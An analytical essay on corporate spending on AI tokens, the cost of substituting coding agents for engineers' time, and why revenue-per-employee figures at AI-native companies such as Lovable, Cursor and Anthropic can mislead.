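Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens grew 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. By the spring of 2026, some technology companies were treating heavy use as a sign of a good employee, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 of tokens. Salesforce set minimum monthly spending targets.

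A Meta employee built a dashboard that ranked the company's 250 heaviest token users. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) reports that Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that one person used about 280 billion. At $1.15 per million tokens, the average price Ramp's customers paid in March, that person's usage would have cost about $320,000. Some employees had agents do research for hours just to move up the ranking.

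Ranking engineers by token use mostly rewards them for their habits. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks and compared their token use with their commits (saved batches of code changes). When an engineer used twice as many tokens in a week, they made about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th. The same engineers tended to be the heaviest users throughout.

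The tokens may still have been useful, because commits don't capture design work or reviewing other people's code. In 89% of the evaluations that technical staff gave in a company survey, they had used the agent for something besides writing code. The engineers also chose how much to use the agents, so the 10% is an association and doesn't show the effect of giving someone a bigger budget.

Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, and its chief operating officer said the link between token spending and useful new features "is not there yet". ServiceNow also reportedly spent its annual AI budget early. A consultant at Bain told the Associated Press that large clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). The consultant gave the example of 20,000 developers at $200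 a month each, which adds up to an unplanned $4 million a month.

Amazon and Meta closed their leaderboards in May, Roytburg reports, and Microsoft cancelled subscriptions to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Uber limited each employee to $1,500 a month, with exceptions on request. Huang and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis talked to more than 50 companies in June and found that most had a cap, but the caps varied widely. An aerospace manufacturer allowed $250 a month, which some heavy users spent in four days, while Workday and Stripe allowed about $2,000. Some employees stretched their allowance by drafting ideas in Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, which didn't count towards the limit, before using Claude or Codex.

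Companies also changed which models their employees used. A travel company with 1,500 staff switched its default from Opus to the cheaper Sonnet, so anyone who wanted Opus had to choose it. Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model, sold slowly. A month after its release, it made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the dollars they spent, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*.

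Huang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of AI companies' finances, thought reports of a pullback were overblown. They expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales to developers to keep adding revenue at the same pace for the rest of the year. But Anthropic's total revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, less than the $6.8 billion rise in the second, according to SaaStr, a publisher and investor for software founders. SaaStr cites an estimate that price cuts cost Anthropic about $600 million in the quarter, which would explain a little over 40% of the slowdown.

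Total token spending by businesses on Ramp was flat in August and September, while their token use kept rising. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips that this had never happened before. August holidays probably explain some of it, since many engineers are away, but Ramp also pointed to price cuts and to businesses moving to mid-tier models. *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) also cites models that need fewer tokens for a particular kind of work.

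The heaviest spenders did cut back in August, although it is hard to say by how much. Ramp first estimated that the top 1% of firms spent about $7,400 per employee in July, then raised the estimate to about $8,000 as late transactions came in. SaaStr later gave Ramp's July figure as $9,873. The estimated August decline also changed, from 9.7% to 13%. The revised figures still show a decline, but July's figure changed by much more than the estimated drop in August.

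Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that spending on Ramp rose 1.65% in October to a new peak. The average token price fell 21% over about the same period, so businesses were probably using almost 30% more tokens for nearly the same money. Spending on OpenRouter has also lagged behind token use since early October.

### Who spends the money

Most businesses spend very little on AI. These are Ramp's medians for October, with the yearly cost for a company of 50 people like the illustrative one:

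| | Per employee per month | 50 employees, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $16.32 | about $9,800 |
| Top 10% of firms | $801 | about $481,000 |
| Top 1% of firms | $10,200 | about $6.1 million |

A firm in the top 1% typically spends about 625 times as much on AI per employee as the median firm. The $400,000 a year assumed for the illustrative company is $667 per employee per month, which would make it a heavy user, not far below the top 10%. At the top 1% rate, its AI bill would equal 61% of its revenue.

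Few companies could afford that just to help their own staff. Huang and colleagues say that many of the heaviest spenders are venture-backed companies that build their products on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so much of their bill probably pays for tokens their customers use. A ten-person company with a popular AI product can spend a huge amount per employee even if its engineers hardly use agents, so the $10,200 is a poor guide to what it costs to equip a programmer.

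According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code costs an average of $150 to $250 per developer per month, and only one user in ten spends more than $30 a day. Token use also varies widely within companies. At JetBrains, the engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as the one at the 10th.

Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, and that engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Customer service is growing fastest, from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects customer service work to go to cheaper, faster models, which would make it a smaller source of revenue than coding.

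Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 American businesses, but startups and technology companies are over-represented, especially in the smaller group whose token use Ramp can see in detail. In June, Huang and colleagues put the median Ramp customer's spending at $136 per employee a year and the median Fortune 500 company's well below $100. Ramp also misses companies outside the United States and anything its customers buy without using its cards or software. It may miss some large companies' use as well, since a company that gets Claude through Amazon's cloud service can pay for it as part of its Amazon bill.

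## How much human work can cheaper tokens replace?

The illustrative company pays its 20 engineers $4 million a year. If it spent as much on AI as Ramp's median customer, its AI bill would be about $9,800. Cheaper tokens therefore save it very little directly, but it can save much more by using tokens in place of engineers' time.

### The cost of one task

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, set out a rule for when that makes sense. A company can get the same acceptable result from a person or from AI, and it picks the cheaper way. For a task that takes a person one hour, it uses AI if:

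*p* × *k* ÷ *γ* + *w* × *v* ≤ *w*

On the right, *w* is the cost of an hour of a person's time. On the left, *k* is the amount of computing the task needs, including retries, *p* is the price per unit of computing, and *γ* (gamma) is the AI's efficiency. The computing bill is *p* × *k* ÷ *γ*, so doubling *γ* halves it. For a software company, this is the token bill. The time people still spend reviewing and correcting the result, as a share of the time the task takes by hand, is *v*. Esposito and Zhang assume *v* is 0.20 rather than measuring it.

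Suppose a task takes an engineer 8 hours at $100 an hour, or $800. An agent needs two attempts of 20 million tokens each, at 60 cents per million, which costs $24. The engineer then spends 2 hours reviewing and correcting the result, which costs $200. The total is $224, a saving of 72%.

The numbers are invented but realistic. The price is about what OpenRouter's customers pay on average for Claude Opus 5.5, and each attempt uses about twice as many tokens as a typical agent conversation on OpenRouter. Agents used an average of 27.2 million tokens in SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming tasks that Bhati (2026) describes in *Beyond Code Generation*.

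Here is how the total changes with cheaper tokens or a different model:

| | Tokens | Engineer's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | | $800 | $800.00 |
| With AI | $24.00 | $200 | $224.00 |
| Tokens 90% cheaper | $2.40 | $200 | $202.40 |
| Free tokens | $0 | $200 | $200.00 |
| Better model: 5 times the price, one attempt, 1 hour of review | $60.00 | $100 | $160.00 |
| Worse model: a tenth of the price, four attempts, 3 hours of review | $4.80 | $300 | $304.80 |

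A 90% fall in the token price saves only $21.60 because the review still costs the same. The better model saves $64 even though its tokens cost five times as much. When tokens are this cheap, the engineer's time makes up most of the cost, so a better model saves more than a cheaper one.

Token prices once mattered for this task. The agent uses 40 million tokens, so AI is cheaper than the engineer only if tokens cost less than $15 per million ($600 ÷ 40). At GPT-4's launch price of $37.50 per million, the tokens alone would have cost $1,500. The price has since fallen far below the threshold, so further cuts hardly affect the decision. Price cuts matter more when a task needs very many tokens or when nobody checks each result. If an assistant answers customers' questions without review, *v* is close to zero and tokens are nearly the whole cost.

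Bhati also lists costs that the example leaves out, such as automated tests, security scans and dealing with failures after release. Bhati proposes measuring the "verification tax", the cost of checking and rework divided by the cost of generating the code. In the example, that is $200 ÷ $24, or about 8. If tokens get 90% cheaper, the ratio rises to about 83 even though review is no slower, so companies should be careful about comparing it over time.

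A bigger omission is that the agent may fail. Bhati reports that only 44% of the code agents produced in SWE-chat, a collection of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents, ended up in users' commits. If the engineer spent two hours reviewing each task and then had to redo 56% of the tasks by hand, the average task would cost $224 + 0.56 × $800 = $672, a saving of 16%. Free tokens would increase the saving to only 19%. This is a pessimistic case, since users who throw away code often just ask the agent for another version.

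Companies also may not know how much time AI is saving them. Dubach (2026) cites a controlled trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they were 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, which were much worse than today's, but the developers' misjudgment is a good reason to time the work rather than rely on engineers' estimates.

### Can review get cheaper too?

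Letting the reviewer skip half of the results would cut the example's cost much more than cheaper tokens do. *The Checking Problem* (2026) examines this for regulated companies. Reviewers had to check all of a plain AI tool's output because nothing indicated which results were likely to be wrong. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, reviewers could check only 49% of the output and stay within the allowed error rate in 17 of 20 configurations. At that rate, the average review in the example would cost $98 instead of $200, and the whole task would cost $122.

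Having the tool check its own work lowered the share to 44%, but it took 2.3 times as long and exceeded the error limit. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which experts grade the AI's answers on pilot tasks and use those grades to decide which later answers to release without review.

These methods might not work as well for software. The engineer spends some of the two hours deciding what the program should do, and a confidence score doesn't help with that. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) separates how new a task is from how easily a computer can check the result. A routine bug fix is easy to check, so an agent can handle it almost alone. A new algorithm with good tests is harder, but the agent can keep trying until the tests pass. For work like product strategy, people have to specify what they want and also judge the result.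 Better checking reduces the time they spend judging, but they still have to work out what to ask for.

Review can get more expensive while it gets faster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that review requires experienced people, who are scarce, and that their pay might rise faster than their efficiency. If the engineer's rate rose from $100 to $130 an hour and better tools cut the review from 2 hours to 1.6, the review would cost $208, $8 more than before. Using AI would still be far cheaper than doing the task by hand, which would cost $1,040 at the new rate.

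### From one task to a team

Suppose that tasks like the one in the example take up 35% of the engineers' time, and that review takes a quarter of the old hours (2 out of 8). The same work now takes:

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.7375

The same work takes about 74% of the old hours, so output per engineer rises by a factor of 1.36 (1 ÷ 0.7375). The illustrative company could match its old output with about 15 engineers (14.75 before rounding). Its total staff would fall from 50 to 45, or 10%.

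The five engineers cost $1 million a year. The 20 engineers, who each work 2,000 hours a year, used to spend about 14,000 hours a year in total on these tasks. That is equal to 1,750 eight-hour tasks, and the tokens for them would cost $42,000. After saving the $1 million and paying for the tokens, the company would almost triple its profit, from $0.5 million to about $1.46 million. A 90% fall in the token price would add only about $38,000 more. The token bill is $233 a month for each of the 15 remaining engineers, which is within the average range that Anthropic gives for Claude Code.

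The 35% is uncertain. Dubach says that writing code takes up 25 to 35% of the work of making software. *How much time do developers spend actually writing code?*, from Sonar, which sells tools that check code, reports a survey in which developers spent 32% of their week writing or improving code. BSSw, a website for scientific programmers, describes a survey of 1,200 engineers and managers by Chainguard, a software security company. The engineers said they spent only about 16% of their week writing code and building new features, and most of the rest on maintenance and similar work. Both companies sell to engineers who want less of that work.

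Coding agents can also help with maintenance. In Sonar's survey, developers spent 19% of their time on maintenance, 12% on testing and 4% on security problems. Anthropic found that over seven months its users spent a smaller share of coding-agent sessions on debugging, while the share spent on running software, analysing data and writing documents grew. This table shows how much difference it makes if AI speeds up more of the engineers' work:

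| What AI speeds up | Hours still needed | Output per engineer | Engineers needed | Total staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% of the work takes a quarter of the time | 88% | 1.14× | 18 | 48 |
| 35% takes a quarter of the time | 74% | 1.36× | 15 | 45 |
| 35% takes a quarter, and everything else takes a fifth less time | 61% | 1.65× | 12 | 42 |
| 67% takes a quarter (writing code, maintenance, testing and security) | 50% | 2.01× | 10 | 40 |

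In the third row, a modest improvement in everything else saves nearly three more engineers. To save that many by speeding up only the original 35% of the work, the company would have to do that work in no time, and it would still need 13 engineers. Even the last row leaves 40 employees, because 30 of the 50 don't work in engineering. To go below 30, the company would also have to use AI in sales, administration or support.

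The savings also depend on whether AI can do several steps in a row. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) show that it can be worth giving AI a step that a person does better, if AI already does the steps before and after it. Suppose a person could do the middle step in one hour, but would need another hour to understand the agent's earlier work and hand the result back. If the agent does the step instead, and this adds half an hour to the final review, the company saves an hour and a half of that person's time. They also found that companies tend to use AI for a step when they use it for the neighbouring steps.

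A company may also be unable to turn the saved hours into fewer staff. Each engineer saves about a quarter of their time, so to go from 20 engineers to 15, the company has to reassign the work of the five who leave. Those five also take some knowledge with them, and in a small company one person may be the only one who understands the billing system.

### Amdahl's law and weak links

The team calculation is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who was interested in how much faster a program runs when several processors share part of the work. If a fraction *f* of the work goes *s* times faster, the whole job goes faster by:

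speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

With *f* = 0.35 and *s* = 4, the overall speed-up is 1.36. If AI did the 35% instantly, with no review, the speed-up would be only 1 ÷ 0.65, or 1.54. Dubach uses the law to argue that doubling coding speed improves the whole process by at most 15 to 25%. The formula gives slightly less, 14 to 21%, for coding shares of 25 to 35%.

Amdahl's law assumes that each piece of finished software needs a fixed amount of every kind of work. In practice a company can swap some work for other work. For example, it can write more automated tests and do less testing by hand. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is zero, no swapping is possible, and higher values mean that it is easier. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use this formula for total output *Y* when the output of each task is *Yᵢ*:

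*Y* = (Σ *Yᵢ*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If σ is below 1, total output cannot exceed that of the scarcest task, even with an infinite amount of every other task. Economists call such tasks weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that desktop computers have about 100 million times more transistors than computers did in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive, since someone still has to decide what to compute.

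For the engineering team, the formula implies these gains in output per engineer:

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding work 4 times faster | Coding work free and instant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.36× | 1.54× |
| 0.25 | 1.41× | 1.78× |
| 1 | 1.62× | No limit |

The value of σ matters little for a fourfold speed-up but a lot if coding becomes free. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimated the σ of 0.25 between the code AI produces and the human work that follows it. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who used every available kind of tool, including agents that work alone, made 180% more commits but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases.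 The 30% is close to the 36% in the example, but that is partly luck, since releases vary greatly in size and the study didn't measure hours.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had used machines only for the tasks they had automated by 1950, even with those machines improving just as fast. Productivity growth here means growth that doesn't come from having more workers or equipment. The estimate is rough because they used ChatGPT to work out which tasks businesses automated each year. But it fits the cost rule, in which making tokens cheaper for work that AI already does saves much less than giving AI new kinds of work.

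### The O-ring argument

Weak links limit how much output AI can add, but they can also make the remaining human work more valuable. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described jobs in which one bad step can ruin everything. He called this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, aleximas gives the example of a programmer whose code only partly works.

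Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to AI. A worker divides a fixed amount of time equally between *n* tasks and does each one with quality *q*. Output is the qualities multiplied together, or *q*ⁿ. If a machine does *k* of the tasks with quality *θ* (theta), the worker has more time for the others, and their quality rises in proportion:

output = *θ*ᵏ × (*q* × *n* ÷ (*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

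Suppose an engineer's job has four tasks, each done at quality *q*, and output is the product of the four qualities. If AI takes over one task at quality *θ*, the engineer can spend a third more time on each of the other three, and output changes from *q*⁴ to 2.37 × *θ* × *q*³. Output rises as long as the AI's quality is more than about 42% of the engineer's, so a fairly bad AI can improve the overall result by giving the engineer time to do everything else better. The formula exaggerates the effect, since it also implies that doubling the engineer's hours would multiply output by 16.

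Engineers can use the hours AI saves to do more of the same work, as in Amdahl's calculation, or to do the remaining work better, as in the O-ring model. A company can also choose to employ fewer people. The illustrative company could keep all 20 engineers and have them spend the saved time talking to customers and fixing design problems, even with AI doing a quarter of the old work.

This doesn't protect a job forever. As AI takes over more tasks, a company has more to gain from automating the last few, because it then saves the whole salary. aleximas gives the example of spending $10 million to automate one task, which makes much more sense if it eliminates a job than if the worker still has 19 other tasks. Gans and Goldfarb also find that companies may have to automate several tasks at once for any of the automation to be profitable, so the change could come suddenly.

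### Will cheaper software create more work for engineers?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that when AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that this depends partly on demand. If workers can produce ten times as much but customers don't want ten times as much (or something much better), the company needs fewer workers.

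The Jevons paradox can apply to workers as well as to coal. At an agency that writes software to order, AI cuts the cost of the 8-hour task from $800 to $224 and the engineer's time on it to 2 hours. If the agency lowers its prices in proportion to its costs, it has to sell four times as many tasks to keep its engineers busy. That requires a price elasticity of demand of about 1.09, slightly above 1 because tokens now make up some of the price. If the elasticity were higher, the agency would hire more engineers.

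The illustrative company is different because it hardly needs more engineers when it gets more customers. It has a reason to keep the five engineers only if more features bring in more revenue. Their pay is $1 million a year, so at an 81% gross margin they have to add about $1.2 million of revenue, or 12%, to cover it.

Demand for engineers could also come from software that nobody would have paid for before. Suppose a small manufacturer wants a planning tool that would save it $5,000. Writing the tool by hand would take 80 hours and cost $8,000, so the manufacturer does without it. At the example's rates, AI lowers the cost to $2,240, so the manufacturer orders the tool and an engineer gets 20 hours of new work. Many companies want tools like this but can't justify the cost, which is probably the best reason to expect demand for software to grow a lot.

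So far there is little sign of this in consumer software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied four marketplaces, including the Apple and Google app stores. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, though one marketplace saw little change. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and a growing share of them found almost no users. The study left out software that companies buy or write for themselves, where demand for things like the planning tool would show up.

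New demand may also take years to arrive. In Esposito and Zhang's model of the whole economy, computing becomes 50% more efficient and starting a new project becomes easier. Companies immediately need fewer hours for their existing products, but finding more customers and launching new products takes time. If the improvement arrives all at once, paid hours drop by 4.6% and take about three years to recover. If it spreads over seven years, which is closer to how quickly companies are adopting AI, hours never fall by more than 0.23%. After 15 years, hours are slightly above where they started, or slightly below if people choose to work less as they get richer, so the long-run effect on jobs remains uncertain.

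The job data are also mixed. Employment in computer systems design, the industry most exposed to language models, has fallen since late 2022. The decline started when the main AI coding tool only suggested code as programmers typed, so something else must have caused at least the early part. Esposito and Zhang cite data from Revelio Labs, which tracks online job profiles and postings. In August 2026, postings in the occupations most exposed to AI were 29% lower relative to the least exposed ones, but the number of people in AI-related jobs had grown 19% since November 2022, compared with 3% for everyone else. Across 72 American industries, job losses at existing workplaces were 1.1 percentage points higher in the more exposed industries, but with a standard error of 1.9, that estimate is too imprecise to show whether AI has affected employment.

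## What do revenue-per-employee figures at AI-native companies show?

Even in the most optimistic case above, the illustrative company needed 40 staff, so its revenue was $250,000 per employee. Some AI-native companies report at least ten times that. They are small for the revenue they report, but the ratio is easy to inflate, and it can be very high for reasons that have little to do with how much work AI does inside the company.

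### The companies behind the claim

Lovable's product builds apps and websites from a written description. *The Keys to AI-Native Software Company Hypergrowth* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites TechCrunch for a headcount of 45 in July 2025 and 146 in March 2026. Over the same months, Lovable's annualised revenue rose from $100 million to more than $400 million, or about $2.7 million per employee by the end. Co-founder Fabian Hedin put revenue at $600 million in September, according to *Now you can have an agent navigate it* (Constantin, 2026). In November the company's head of growth wrote that it was over $600 million (Verna, 2026, *How did Lovable grow so fast?*). All of these revenue figures come from the company, and no outsider has publicly audited them.

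Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, grew even faster. In *Cursor Went From 1M to 1B Revenue in Two Years*, Walker (2025) of Carta, which sells software to startups and their investors, calls its growth unprecedented. Talwar, in *$4M Revenue Per Employee Is the New Benchmark*, reports that it had $2 billion in annualised revenue and roughly 300 employees in early 2026, or $6.7 million per employee. By June it had 700 employees and a reported $2.7 billion, according to 鲍 in *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. That is $3.9 million per employee.

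Talwar, a consultant who advises executives on AI, also gives the usual figures for Gamma, a presentation software company: $100 million in annualised revenue, about 50 employees and more than two years of profits.

| Company | Date | Annualised revenue | Staff | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable | July 2025 | $100M | 45 | $2.2M |
| Lovable | March 2026 | over $400M | 146 | $2.7M |
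| Gamma | by early 2026 | $100M | about 50 | $2.0M |
| Cursor | early 2026 | $2.0B | about 300 | $6.7M |
| Cursor | June 2026 | $2.7B | 700 | $3.9M |

Estimates of revenue per employee at Midjourney, which sells an image generator, range from about $2 million to $18 million. The company is private and doesn't publish accounts, so people combine whatever revenue and headcount figures they can find. Dividing $200 million in revenue by 11 employees gives $18 million each, and dividing it by 100 gives $2 million.

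Ordinary software companies earn far less revenue per employee. SaaS Capital's median for private companies is about $141,000, so Gamma's figure is 14 times the median and Cursor's June figure is 27 times. According to Tunguz's *If AI continues on its current trajectory or accelerates*, most listed software companies have between $100,000 and $400,000 of annual recurring revenue per employee. Revenue per employee was already rising before coding agents existed. In *The Software Industry's Productivity Boom* (2023), Tunguz found that it had doubled since 2013, with top performers at $400,000. American consumer prices rose by about 30% over that decade, so the increase after inflation was closer to 50%.

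### The leaderboard and the one-person company

Many popular comparisons start from the Lean AI leaderboard, a list of companies with high revenue and few staff. Henry Shi, a startup founder, began it in March 2025 to track progress towards the first one-person company worth a billion dollars, an idea Shi took from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Launching the Official Lean AI Leaderboard* (2025), Shi contrasts a founder with $1 billion of annualised revenue and 30 employees with the "traditional" company Shi had built, which had $150 million and more than 200 employees. But $150 million across 200 people is $750,000 each, about five times the median for private software companies, so Shi's old company was already unusual, even if it had somewhat more staff than that.

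Web Strategist's *Lean Unicorn Club*, a post by a conference speaker, uses the leaderboard to compare AI startups with traditional software companies. The top ten startups average $3.4 million in revenue per employee, against $610,000 for the traditional companies. The post includes only startups worth at least $1 billion and leaves out the messaging app Telegram because its finances are unclear. The $610,000 figure is well above the range Tunguz gives for listed companies, so the claimed fivefold gap depends a lot on which traditional companies are used for comparison. Against SaaS Capital's median, the gap would be 24-fold.

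The companies on the leaderboard are small, but they are generally not one-person businesses. Web Strategist's *Anatomy of a Super Lean AI Startup* finds an average of 19 staff across 35 companies. Two thirds had raised venture capital, with an average of $32 million.

Some companies are even smaller, but much less information is available about their revenue. The Star's *Built to stay small*, a Bloomberg article from May 2025, describes Lex, a three-person company that makes a writing assistant, and Sailplane, a six-person company that builds AI agents for engineers. Shortwave, which makes email software, shrank from 15 employees to six after parting with people whose use of AI did not satisfy its founder.

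The article takes its headcounts from interviews with the founders, gives no revenue for any of these companies, and describes their business models as largely unproven. The headcounts show that a few people can make and run a product, which was also possible before AI. Checking a claim that one person earns hundreds of millions of dollars would require the company's accounts, including its payments to outside firms for work such as customer support.

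### Which revenue, and how many staff?

Anthropic filed detailed accounts in autumn 2026 because it planned to go public. It reported more than $6.6 million of revenue per employee for the 12 months to September, up from $1.4 million a year before, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

That calculation uses revenue the company had actually earned. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, estimates annualised revenue of $80 billion at the end of October. The same 5,300 employees then yield very different ratios:

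| Revenue used | Amount | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Earned in the 12 months to September 2026 | $35.3B | $6.7M |
| Earned in July to September 2026, times four | $67.8B | $12.8M |
| Annualised at the end of October 2026 | $80.0B | $15.1M |

The $15.1 million estimate assumes that October's pace lasts a year and nobody joins. The $6.7 million figure is more solid but biased low rather than high, because it divides a year's revenue by the number of staff at the end of the year, many of whom had only just arrived. Anthropic's workforce grew 5.6-fold in 21 months, from about 940 employees at the end of 2024.

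The same issue affects Lovable. If its annualised revenue grew by a constant percentage each month from $100 million in July 2025 to $400 million in March 2026, it earned about $144 million over those eight months. It earned at most about $33 million in the four months before that, because its annualised revenue was still below $100 million. Its revenue for the full year was therefore at most about $177 million, less than half of the headline $400 million. That is about $1.2 million for each of its 146 employees. The $2.7 million figure reasonably describes annualised revenue per employee in March, but an average employee didn't bring in that much over the year.

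Annualised revenue also counts a customer who pays for one month to build one app as if they would pay for twelve. This matters less for companies whose customers sign yearly contracts.

Headcounts go out of date too, because companies tend to announce revenue more often than staff numbers. Stan (2026), in *Lovable*, reports $500 million of annualised revenue in June next to a March headcount of 146, which gives $3.4 million per employee. But Lovable's staff had been growing by about 16% a month. At that rate it would have had about 227 employees by June, and revenue per employee would have been $2.2 million, the same as in July 2025. Dividing September's $600 million by March's headcount gives $4.1 million, which would look like rapid progress even if the true ratio had not changed.

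Epoch AI handles this problem similarly for OpenAI and Anthropic. It assumes that their staff numbers have kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months, and it calls the resulting ratios approximate. Even for listed companies, the ratio depends on the date. Nvidia's annual filing gave $5.1 million in revenue per employee when Forbes's list gave $4.4 million.

Some published rankings contain much larger errors. *AI's Most Efficient Innovators*, by the job-search company Jobright, lists Anthropic with 750 employees and $1.7 million in revenue per employee, which implies revenue of about $1.3 billion. But Anthropic's annualised revenue was only $1 billion at the start of 2025, when it already had 940 staff. Jobright probably combined 2025 revenue with a 2024 headcount.

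A December 2025 ranking of AI companies in the trade magazine DirectIndustry (2025) put Anthropic eighth, with $87 million of revenue and $66,900 per employee. Anthropic's revenue that year was $4.6 billion, about 50 times as much, so the ranking could make the company look very inefficient. The ranking put "Copilot" first, with 94 employees, although Copilot is a Microsoft product and is supported by the rest of Microsoft.

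### Contractors and expensive staff

Revenue per employee also depends on which workers a company employs directly. If the illustrative company replaces its six support workers with an outside firm for the same $900,000, its headcount falls from 50 to 44 and its revenue per employee rises from $200,000 to $227,000. If it also replaces ten engineers with contractors at the same cost, headcount falls to 34 and revenue per employee rises to $294,000. Its profit is still $0.5 million, and the same number of people do the work.

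The figures for Lovable, Cursor and Gamma count only employees, so they exclude any outside moderators, recruiters or support agents. This could matter a lot for a company with a few dozen staff. Counting ten full-time contractors would lower Gamma's ratio from $2 million to about $1.7 million, but would barely change the ratio for a company the size of Anthropic.

Revenue per employee also ignores differences in pay, and AI companies compete for some very expensive people. Anthropic's personnel costs were $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, much of it in shares. Even if it already had all 5,300 employees in June, that is almost $600,000 each in six months. Its revenue over the same period was $16.3 billion, or about $5.20 for each dollar spent on staff, compared with about $1.18 for the illustrative company. Anthropic's lead is therefore about fourfold by this measure, but 33-fold in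 revenue per employee.

### Growth that outruns hiring

Companies need time to recruit and train people, so a fast-growing company usually has fewer employees than it will eventually need for its current revenue. If revenue grows by a factor of *g* a year and hiring runs *L* years behind, then:

reported ratio = normal ratio × *g*^*L*

A company that quadruples its revenue every year and hires six months late will have twice its normal revenue per employee (4^0.5 = 2). For a company growing 20% a year, the same delay adds only about 10%. Late hiring could explain part of the gap between Lovable and a typical software company, but nowhere near all of it.

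Cursor may be an example of hiring catching up with revenue. Between early 2026 and June, its revenue rose by 35% while its staff more than doubled, from about 300 to 700. Revenue per employee fell by 42%, from $6.7 million to below the $4 million in Talwar's title. However, the count of 300 could have been out of date, in which case revenue per employee was never that high.

High growth might mean that AI makes staff much more productive, but it could also mean that customers badly want the product. Verna, who was also responsible for growth at Dropbox, SurveyMonkey and Amplitude, writes that those companies did well but never grew like Lovable. Verna compares the company to a raft and a fast-moving market to the river that creates the opportunity. If that is right, much of Lovable's revenue per employee comes from selling the right thing at the right time.

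Some companies with extreme ratios have nothing to do with AI. *Radical Lean* (2025) cites Tether, which sells a cryptocurrency backed by dollars and made $13 billion of profit with fewer than 200 employees, or more than $65 million of profit per employee. Tether needs few people because looking after twice as many dollars takes hardly any more work. Epoch AI likewise warns that the ratio depends heavily on the industry, and that financial companies can earn much more per employee than labour-intensive ones.

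### A list of winners

Lists of the most efficient companies leave out failed startups. Shi's leaderboard selects companies for high revenue and small teams, so it can't show how often small teams get high revenue. *The AI Leaderboard*, a similar list, has the stated aim of inspiring the next generation of builders. Rike and Buchanan try to explain what Cursor, ElevenLabs (which makes synthetic voices), Gamma and Lovable "get right", but a company that did the same things and found no customers would not have been in their sample.

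Suppose 1,000 startups each have 20 employees and use AI in the same way. Ten of them have a hit product and $60 million each in annual revenue, and the other 990 have $2 million each. A list of the top ten would show $3 million in revenue per employee, close to the $3.4 million in *Lean Unicorn Club*. The average across all 1,000 would be $129,000, slightly below the median that SaaS Capital finds for ordinary software companies.

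The average startup has far lower sales per employee than the companies on the leaderboard. The nearly 95,000 American startups that Gupta and colleagues studied averaged roughly $62,000 of sales per employee. Web Strategist describes the leaderboard as the top 1% of startups, but it lists only 35 companies, and 1% of the startups in that study would be about 950.

If startups rarely reached $100 million with 45 people before, and several do now, then something has changed among the most successful startups. Walker thinks that such growth has redefined what investors consider "great", which makes it harder for companies that are merely growing well to raise money. But a change among the most successful startups doesn't show what a founder should expect.

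### Gross profit per employee

Some AI-native companies pay much of their revenue to the companies whose models they use. Suppose two companies each have 20 employees and $40 million of revenue, or $2 million per employee. One writes most of its own software and has an 80% gross margin, while the other mainly resells answers from a frontier model and has a 20% gross margin.

| | 80% gross margin | 20% gross margin |
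|---|---|---|
| Revenue per employee | $2.0M | $2.0M |
| Direct costs per employee | $0.4M | $1.6M |
| Gross profit per employee | $1.6M | $0.4M |
| Left after paying each employee $200,000 | $1.4M | $0.2M |

The second company has a quarter of the first company's gross profit per employee and a seventh of the money left after pay. It is also more exposed to increases in token use. If its direct costs are all tokens and it uses 10% more of them without charging more, the money left after pay falls by $160,000 per employee, or 80%. The first company would lose $40,000 per employee, or about 3%.

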